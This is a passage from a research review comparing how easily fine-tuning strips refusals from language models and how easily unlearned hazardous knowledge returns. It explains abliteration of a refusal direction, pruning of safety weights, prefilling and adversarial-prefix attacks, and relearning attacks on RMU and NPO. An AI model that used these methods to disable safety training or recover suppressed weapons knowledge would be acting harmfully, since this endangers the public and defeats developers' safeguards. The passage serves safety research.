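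The cell that combines the same reworded requests with refusals was meant to be the decisive control, because it keeps the unusual wording but removes the change from refusing to answering. Safety didn't fall, but the result is useless as evidence because a model that refuses almost everything will pass any test of harmful requests. With one fixed refusal as the target, the model gave that exact sentence in reply to everything, including all 200 ordinary requests in a separate test. With 154 different refusals as targets, it still refused 66.5% of the ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues call this cell unresolved, and they didn't run the fourth, in which the model learns to refuse requests it tends to accept. Only two of the four cells therefore give usable results, and the design as a whole doesn't yet show that the direction of the change causes the loss of safety.

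In other experiments in the paper, the researchers took 100 harmless requests and chose four rewordings of each, from mild to strongly refusal-provoking, to make four datasets with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, each from a single run. Because the answers were the same in every set, their format and novelty can't explain why the ratings rose with the refusal rate. The size of the change to the model's weights might explain it, since training on an answer changes the weights more when the model gives that answer a lower probability.

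A test with inserted words suggests that a large push away from refusing isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues added alarming words to harmless requests, either scattered throughout or together at the end. The model initially refused 91% of the requests with scattered words and 94% of those with words at the end. After training, it answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase when the training words had been scattered, but only 5% when they had been at the end. The researchers think a model can learn to ignore words in a predictable place without changing its general readiness to refuse. When the push was small, its effect didn't spread far, wherever the words were placed.

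They also compared the changes in the weights, but this comparison only weakly supports the idea that this training resembles harmful training. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the weight changes from their data had a similarity of 0.30 to those from the *Shadow Alignment* examples, compared with 0.29 for the original harmless wording. The gap stayed small, 0.23 against 0.20, when the researchers looked only at the weights where their data and the original wording had differed most.

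If the effect is real, it suggests that the models' mistaken refusals and their justified ones depended on something in common, perhaps how the request sounds or a general tendency to refuse. If a model had refused to help with a poisoning because someone could die, training it to answer harmless questions that sound alarming should not have changed that refusal.

But the change was only partial. Training on these harmless examples gave Llama-3.1-8B a harm rating of 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones, so many of the answers that the phrase search counted as compliance can't have been very harmful. The model may often have given harmless answers to harmful requests, as its training examples had taught it to do with requests that only sounded harmful. The largest model in these experiments had eight billion weights, and larger models may distinguish the two kinds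 of request better.

### Refusals also come back quickly

Restoring refusals can be about as easy as removing them. The simplest remedy is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added safe examples (harmful requests with refusals) to the 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 safe examples, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. In the Alpaca run, 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 made no further difference. The model did not return to its original rate in either case.

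Training on refusals afterwards works much better. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first trained three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each one ten times on a single refusal of a general request about computer security. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
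| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked when the harmful data had included the same security question with a harmful answer. Models that had learned a useful task along with the harmful examples kept it. For example, Llama scored 97.3 on writing database queries before the repair and 97.1 after it. Training on harmless database queries had weakened GPT-4.1's refusals, and training on ten refusals, the minimum number of examples OpenAI's service accepts, brought the model from 12.4% back to 0%.

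The order of training probably explains much of the difference from Qi and colleagues' results with mixed data. In a mixture, the harmful examples keep counteracting the refusals until training ends, whereas here the single refusal came after all the harmful examples. The repair therefore offers no lasting protection, since whoever trains the model next could presumably remove the refusals again.

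One refusal was enough to restore refusals for many kinds of request, just as the effect of harmful examples spreads to categories they don't cover. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, a refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate of harmful answers across all categories from 95.2% to 0.6%. A refusal about malware was the least effective of those tested and still lowered it to 16.4%. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradients of refusals and found that the gradient of one general refusal lay mostly in a few directions, which largely matched those for a set of 256 refusals.

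The match between different refusals is consistent with a shared behavior. The small number of directions is less informative, because each token of an example adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix. Any short text will therefore produce a fairly concentrated gradient, whatever it teaches.

### Recovery without undoing the damage

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, published a different kind of recovery in August 2026. They started from abliterated models, whose refusal direction an edit had disabled. If d is that direction, as a vector of length 1, and W is a matrix that writes into the model's running internal state, the full edit replaces W with

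W′ = W − ddᵀW

The term ddᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along d, so removing all of it leaves the matrix unable to produce any output in that direction. For two of the five models, the researchers removed only part of this term. They then fine-tuned the models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset not designed to restore refusals.

The edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. Recovery varied by model. Qwen3-14B went from 12% to 86% and Llama-3-8B from 4% to 45%, while SOLAR-10.7B returned to 62%, slightly above its original 60%. Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, so the models were refusing in some other way. Glass and colleagues didn't trace how, or test whether the old refusal direction still played a part.

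About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, which are the most likely cause of the recovery. They may also explain why ordinary instruction data strengthened refusals here but weakened them in the earlier experiments, where researchers had filtered refusals out. The same training changed the refusal rate of unedited models only slightly, from an average of 90% to 94%. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals, so it's unclear from this study how many are needed for the recovery.

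Reinforcement learning on a different dataset barely restored refusals, leaving the average refusal rate at 7%. The edited models seldom refused, so there were few refusals to reinforce. The two runs differed in data and settings as well as method, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is generally worse at restoring refusals.

### Survival, or an easy lesson

Fast recovery has two possible explanations. The attack may have left most of the model's refusal mechanism intact, so that one example was enough to reactivate it. Or refusing may be so simple that one example can teach it to almost any model. The repaired models in *Safety at One Shot* gave harmful answers less often than they had originally, with Mistral's rate falling from 23.6% to 16.4%. This suggests that the training did more than restore the old behavior, though the differences for Llama and Qwen are small.

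The failed control of Wang and colleagues shows that refusing everything is easy to teach, but teaching a model to refuse only the right requests is harder. A single refusal about computer security contains no information about fraud or hate speech. If a repaired model refuses requests about those topics and still writes database queries, it must be telling them apart with an ability it had before the repair. So some harm recognition probably survived the attack. The evidence for this would be stronger if the test had included harmless requests that sound dangerous. The main results of Zhang and colleagues use database queries, math problems and chat summaries, which are so unlike harmful requests that a model could separate them by wording alone.

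Even accurate refusals wouldn't prove that the tendency to refuse had survived, because a model may learn to recognize harm in pretraining. To test whether it had survived, researchers could compare the attacked model with one that never had safety training. They would take the pretrained version of the same model, teach it to follow instructions without showing it any refusals, and train it on the same harmful examples. Then they would train both models on one refusal and test them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. If the comparison model came to refuse as widely and as accurately as the attacked one, refusal would be easy to teach, and its quick return wouldn't be evidence of survival. If the comparison model needed many more examples, some of the original safety training must have survived. The comparison would be imperfect, because web text now includes many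 refusals by chatbots, and the pretrained model may have learned to refuse from them. As with the ten-example attacks, researchers would also need to know how easily the models learn something unrelated to safety, such as answering in verse.

When supposedly removed knowledge returns after brief training, researchers usually conclude that the model never lost it. By that standard, fine-tuning attacks don't remove refusals either, but the return of knowledge is stronger evidence of survival than the return of refusals. A model can copy a whole refusal from one training example, but a few facts about chemistry don't contain the rest of the subject. If a model recovers facts that are missing from its new training data, it must have kept them.

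## Experiments that try to remove knowledge

To make a language model forget something, researchers usually train it further on the text it should forget, called the forget set, with an objective that makes the model worse on that text. They also train it on a retain set, which represents what the model should keep, to limit the damage. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model never trained on the forget set. Pretraining the model again without that text would achieve this but takes too much compute, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result with brief fine-tuning.

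### Making the text less probable

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make the training text y more probable after a prompt x. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and looks for weights that make it less probable:

minimize over θ: log p(y | x; θ)

If the probability of a passage falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −2.3 to −6.9, and it keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the passage, which also damages the model's performance on other text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent. LLMU lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while the model's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

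Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the process down as it succeeds. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give its loss as

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where r = p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating this gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). This factor starts at 1, when r = 1. If β is 0.1 and a passage has become 10²⁰ times less probable, which is easily possible for a long passage, the factor is about 0.02 and the update is very small.

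Both methods change the probability of particular sentences, and neither formula has a term that represents a fact. A model can therefore satisfy either formula by losing the fact, by losing only the wording, or by producing gibberish whenever the subject comes up.

### Disturbing the model's activations

Li and colleagues proposed a method that works on the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. They called it CUT in one version of their paper and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in the other. RMU chooses a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. The model then reads text from the forget set, and the loss penalizes the distance between its activations M(t) at each token t and a large multiple of u:

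L_forget = average over tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

Next the model reads text from the retain set. A frozen copy of the original model reads it too, and the loss penalizes any difference between the two sets of activations:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Training minimizes L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets the weight on preservation. After enough steps, the layer processes a sentence about general history as before, but turns a sentence about a dangerous pathogen into something close to a fixed, oversized noise vector. Li and colleagues think that later layers can't process activations this large. CUT worked similarly, but pushed the activations along a direction derived from keywords for the hazardous subjects.

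RMU changes weights in only three neighboring layers, so any fact stored in the weights of other layers remains intact after unlearning. The later layers no longer receive the input needed to use it.

Dang and colleagues found further signs that the method works by interference. They tested a variant that adds a chosen direction to the activations, starting with directions that represent concepts. Pushing the activations for hazardous text toward truthfulness, French or refusal lowered the hazardous-knowledge score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 54.4% to 28.2%, 26.1% and 26.7%, respectively. A random direction worked about as well if it stayed the same throughout. When the researchers drew a new one at every step, the score fell only to 53.1%, apparently because the pushes cancelled out. French has nothing to do with biological weapons, so the score must have fallen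 because the activations were displaced, regardless of the direction's meaning. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues also built the test that most of these studies use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and later studies use 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and removed those they considered too sensitive to publish.

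Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Because the score uses these probabilities, it can reveal knowledge in a model that would refuse to answer in conversation. Guessing yields 25% on average. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 64% corresponds to knowing about half the answers and 30% to about 7%.

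RMU did well on this test:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The biology scores remain a little above chance. Random guessing would rarely score 31% on more than a thousand questions, but a model can also gain a few points by ruling out implausible options.

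Li and colleagues ran two checks on whether the scores were misleading. They had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with CUT. They also trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to predict the right answer from the activations of models treated with RMU. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

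The average MMLU score hides losses in neighboring subjects. After CUT, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% on virology and from 63.0% to 50.0% on computer security, but only from 65.3% to 64.6% on college biology. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

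RMU may impair introductory virology only because that material resembles the forget set, if the method scrambles the activations for any text that does. The loss would then show how coarsely the method selects its target. It would not be evidence that facts are tangled together and refusals aren't, even though abliteration can remove refusals with hardly any loss elsewhere.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

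Recovered answers are evidence of hidden knowledge only if the new training data neither contains the tested facts nor allows anyone to infer them.

Suppose K stands for the tested facts, θᵤ for the weights after unlearning, and D for the new training data. Training computes new weights θ′ from θᵤ and D. If D is independent of both K and θᵤ, then

I(K; θ′) ≤ I(K; θᵤ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Training on such data can't add information about the tested facts, so whatever the model reveals about them afterwards was already in its weights. Real data about biology is never fully independent of other facts about biology, but researchers can make the overlap small.

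In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. Their attacker trains the model on some of the facts that a method was supposed to remove, then tries to recover others that can't be guessed from those. For knowledge from pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

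That figure overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. A model that originally scored 64% would keep 39% of its original accuracy by guessing alone. If its score had fallen to 30% and then risen to about 56%, which is 88% of the original, it would still have regained a little over three quarters of what it lost.

### Recovering exact words and rare names

Li and colleagues' own test can't show whether a model recovered hidden knowledge or learned it again. They used CUT to unlearn cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a cybersecurity corpus until the loss stopped falling, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Their appendix calls this corpus the retain set in one place and the forget set in another. If it was the forget set, the model could have learned some of the material afresh. The researchers concluded that their method, which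 they had designed mainly for companies that keep their weights private, doesn't prevent relearning in models with public weights.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, controlled the data more carefully. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. The paragraphs contained no direct answer to any test question. After training on these, models answered 70 questions in their own words, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and relearning raised it to 5.2, while with NPO the scores were 1 and 5.08. (These are the results for unlearning with LoRA adapters, which Hu and colleagues found especially easy to reverse.)

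However, the judge rated mainly how relevant an answer was to the question. One unlearned model they quote had produced broken fragments of text. Training on almost any readable prose might make its output fluent again, and a fluent but wrong answer could then score much higher. The rise from 1.67 to 5.2 is therefore weaker evidence about knowledge than a similar rise on the multiple-choice test would be.

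Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, tried to make it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about three of the characters, with no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of an 80-word passage, the model then reproduced the second half much more closely than it had just after unlearning, especially if the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The excerpt's exact wording can't be inferred from those facts, so it must have survived in the weights.

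To find out why related text has this effect, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with lists of first names. A model memorized lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more probable again, so did "Mark", although the new data never included it. The model produced the pair in all the test cases when it had occurred seven times in each original list, in 23% when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names improbable without removing the association between them, and the strength of that association determined whether relearning one name could restore the other.

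Recovery became harder the longer the unlearning had run. In two of the experiments with names and book titles, recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time only when unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning may remove more of the knowledge, or it may leave the knowledge in place but make it harder to recover.

### Ten examples from general biology

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing unlearning with refusal training. The researchers used three methods to keep one model, Zephyr-7B, from revealing hazardous biology knowledge. Two were unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety training method, used here to teach the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the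 retain set, which consists of general biology papers and excludes the papers behind the test questions.

| Protection | WMDP biology, protected | After 10 general-biology examples | Share of the loss regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The unprotected model had scored 64.4%. After those ten examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten passages of general biology can't have taught it 400 specialized facts. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully.

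Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without training the model. They compared the activations of the original and the unlearned model, found one direction per layer that accounted for the difference, and removed it while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as high as the original. One direction per layer is far too little to encode the answers to a thousand questions, so the answers must have come from the model. This also explains why Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing, because the interference had kept the answers from forming in the activations while the weights that produce them were intact.

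A prompt could also recover some of the knowledge. Li and colleagues had run an automated search for 2,500 steps without finding a prompt that got a sensible answer from a model treated with CUT. But Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way RMU works, and their best prefix raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

In these results, unlearning was not consistently harder to reverse than refusal training: RMU was easier to reverse, and NPO was harder. But the DPO model differed from an ordinary safety-trained chatbot. Its training had directly penalized the correct option, and its accuracy fell to near chance even though refusals don't affect the test score. It had also lost more general ability than the others, scoring 49.7% on MMLU against 58.1% for the original model. Łucki and colleagues measured accuracy throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the DPO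 model stopped refusing.

Recovering a multiple-choice score also doesn't guarantee that a model can use the knowledge. Some of the prefixes that restored the RMU model's accuracy left it unable to hold a sensible conversation. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a model treated with RMU easily relearned multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences on the same subjects. So the model still had the facts, but its ability to write about them at length was partly blocked.

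### How closely related the data has to be

Łucki and colleagues call their ten examples unrelated, and in the sense that matters for their argument they are, since they don't contain the answers. But they come from the same field. Text about a different field might not have the same effect, and Hu and colleagues tested this with their lists of names. They retrained the model on several kinds of text and counted how often it produced the unlearned pair:

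| Text used for retraining | Pair recovered |
| --- | --- |
| English lists of names ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English lists of women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Fine-tuning on gibberish, which carries no information about the pair, still restored a little knowledge of it, presumably because any change to the weights disturbs the suppression somewhat. Data close to the hidden knowledge restores far more, probably because it reactivates the parts of the network that unlearning had suppressed.

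If fine-tuning on unrelated data fails to restore knowledge, the knowledge may still be there, because the data may not have affected the suppressed part. Failure would be more convincing evidence of removal if fine-tuning also failed with closely related data that omitted the answers, the kind of data used in Deeb and Roger's evaluation. Refusals seem to depend less on how closely the data is related, since fine-tuning on even harmless lists and math problems can weaken them.

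### Knowledge a model never had

These experiments lack a control model that never learned the facts. If such a model also reached 60% after ten examples, that result would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models with earlier protections could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, so they lacked the facts but kept the ability to reason with them.

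The attack on the filtered models was much more direct than the one by Łucki and colleagues, because it used the dangerous subject matter itself. It still worked very slowly, which is good evidence that unlearned models recover quickly because they already have the knowledge. The result also shows that removing knowledge is possible in principle, although brief training seems to fail to remove it after a model has learned it.

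Only whoever pretrains a model can filter its training data, and someone has to decide which of billions of documents are dangerous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept the dangerous text in pretraining but tried to confine what the model learns from it. Text labeled as covering the unwanted subject updates only a reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after pretraining. The researchers used this method to remove biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then took seven times as many steps to restore the knowledge as it did after RMU. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, so it's uncertain how well the separation would hold at scale.

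### Losing refusals and gaining ability

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on hacking challenges. They also trained it to comply with unsafe requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do.

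Even so, the resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, they may have been slightly ahead of other open-weight models of the time. For comparison, Russinovich and colleagues later removed most refusals from the smaller gpt-oss model by training on a single request.

So a developer with ample resources found it easy to remove refusals and hard to add much dangerous ability. This asymmetry differs from the one in the unlearning experiments because it concerns knowledge and skill the model hadn't yet acquired. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material on chemical and biological weapons out of the pretraining data, which may have kept the model's initial ability low. The comparison with o3 gives a useful upper limit for 2025, but it doesn't measure how much training it takes to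 add a given amount of ability.

### Comparing the costs

| What changed | Study | Model | Examples or steps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals removed | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | answers with the top harm rating 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Refusals restored | *Safety at One Shot* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 refusal, repeated ten times | harmful answers 95.5% → 0.0% |
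| Biology restored after RMU | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 10 general-biology examples | accuracy 29.9% → 61.6% |
| Biology restored after NPO | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 10 general-biology examples | accuracy 29.5% → 52.7% |
| Biology restored after refusal training | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 10 general-biology examples | accuracy 27.9% → 57.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge restored after gradient ascent | Hu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | general text related to 15 questions | judge's score 1.67 → 5.2 out of 10 |
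| Cybersecurity restored after CUT | Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B | a cybersecurity corpus, until the loss was steady | performance recovered |
| Pretraining knowledge restored after three methods | Deeb and Roger | various | other facts that the method should have removed | at least 88% of original accuracy |
| Refusals and hazardous knowledge both reduced | Dang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 500 steps | refusals 98.1% → 1.9%; accuracy 58.7% → 38.4% |
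| Biological threats taught to filtered models | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | up to 10,000 steps | substantial resistance |

Only the three rows from Łucki and colleagues are directly comparable, because they use the same model, examples and test. An example can be anything from a sentence to a scientific paper. The test in the top row measures how a model answers requests, while most of the tests below it measure what a model knows.

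None of these studies set out to remove refusals and knowledge from the same model with the same amount of training. The experiment by Dang and colleagues comes closest. They trained Llama-3-8B on hazardous text to remove the part of its activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. After 500 steps, the model had lost nearly all its refusals and about 60% of the above-chance part of its hazardous-knowledge score, and its MMLU score had fallen from 63.8% to 55.1%. But the researchers chose the direction they targeted for its connection with refusal, so the loss of refusals was to be expected, and the lost knowledge may only have been masked.

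A proper comparison would also have to account for the order of training. Refusal training and unlearning both make small changes to a model after pretraining, and ten examples can undo much of either. Refusals may therefore be fragile more because the model learned them late than because they concern harm. Deeb and Roger found some evidence that timing matters when they compared facts from pretraining with facts learned in later fine-tuning. Their results suggest that tests on the later facts overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining. Researchers could extend this work by teaching a model harmless new facts and refusals at the same late stage, with the same number of examples, and then trying to remove each.

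## Where refusal and knowledge sit in the network

Refusal may be easy to remove because models learn it late in training. Another possible reason is that it depends on a small part of the network. If one internal signal or a few weights control refusal, a small change can disable it without removing knowledge that depends on weights throughout the network. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of models and checking what stops working.

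### One direction for refusing

A token's activation is a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a plane, a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the activation h just after the end of each request, and took the difference between the two averages:

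r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

Each layer gives its own candidates for r. The researchers kept the one that best suppressed refusals when they removed it and best caused refusals when they added it, with little other change to the model. To remove it from an activation, they subtracted the part of the activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r / |r|²) r

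Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (7, 5) for harmful requests and (4, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4) and |r|² = 9 + 16 = 25. One harmful request has the activation (10, 5). Its dot product with r is 30 + 20 = 50, so the formula subtracts 50/25 = 2 copies of r and leaves (4, −3). A harmless request with the activation (7, 1) has a dot product of 25, so it loses one copy of r and also ends up at (4, −3). Later layers therefore receive the same numbers for both requests. Adding r to the harmless request's original activation gives (10, 5), the same as the harmful request's. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves most differences between requests in place, and the model can still identify what the user wants.

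Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on 159 harmful requests after Arditi and colleagues built the removal into the weights, an edit now known as abliteration. The original models ran with their default system prompts.

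| Model | Original | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edit hardly changed the models' knowledge. In the largest model of each of the five families, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points and school math scores by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell slightly in all five.

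The Llama-2 results show that the direction isn't always the whole mechanism of refusal. With Llama-2's system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the 70B model carried out only 4.4% of the requests even with the direction removed. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompt alone doesn't explain the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of its effect, but they note that it could represent "harm" or "danger". The yoga answer fits either reading, since the model may have represented yoga as dangerous and therefore refused, or started to refuse and then generated a reason.

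The direction's strength seems to depend on the content of the request. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, researchers examined the eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the direction. When a request is harmful, these heads normally draw on its words. When the researchers appended a string of characters that gets the model to comply, the heads drew on that string instead, and the direction stayed about as weak as it is for harmless requests. This result comes from one small model and one string, but it suggests that the direction's strength is set late in a computation that starts with processing the request.

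### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights responsible for refusals in two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated separately how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for giving ordinary answers, then set to zero the weights that ranked high only for refusals. Removing about 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the models kept most of their accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning.

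Three percent of a model with seven billion weights is still about 200 million weights. It isn't very surprising that the model stayed useful without them, because the method spares the weights that matter most for ordinary answers. Removing them was enough to disable refusals, which is the more informative result.

Wei and colleagues then tried to protect the models by freezing these weights during fine-tuning. This helped only against small changes to the model, and fine-tuning attacks still worked. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original refusal mechanism. If so, a model can stop refusing while the weights that produced its refusals stay unchanged, much as they do under a LoRA adapter.

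### The first few words of an answer

Refusal may also be compact in another sense, if safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this by comparing safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, one token at a time. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study that removed refusals with ten examples.) They gave both versions a harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer y, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

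D(k) = Σᵥ p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 90% and some other word 10%, while the pretrained model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. If the probabilities are 55% and 45% in one model and 50% each in the other, it is 0.005.

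For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. This fits how these models refuse, as Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting an answer with a refusal can be enough to make even a pretrained model safe. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text presumably contains many refusals, and people who have just said they cannot help rarely go on to help. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

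When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer. This test shows more directly than the divergence does that the models' resistance is weak once an answer is under way. Any two competent models might agree about the later tokens, because a harmful answer becomes easier to predict the more of it they have read.

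This would help explain how a few examples can undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the errors, the gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were all largest at the first tokens of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model already had the knowledge for the rest of the answer, so training mostly had to change how the answer began.

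The concentration on the first tokens seems to come from the training data and not from a limit on what models can learn. Training examples almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology never produces harmful text for training to penalize. When Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the divergence at later tokens grew and the model often became more robust against attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) got a similar result by training in stages. The average suppression of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe answers was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training.

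### Weights that support harmful answers

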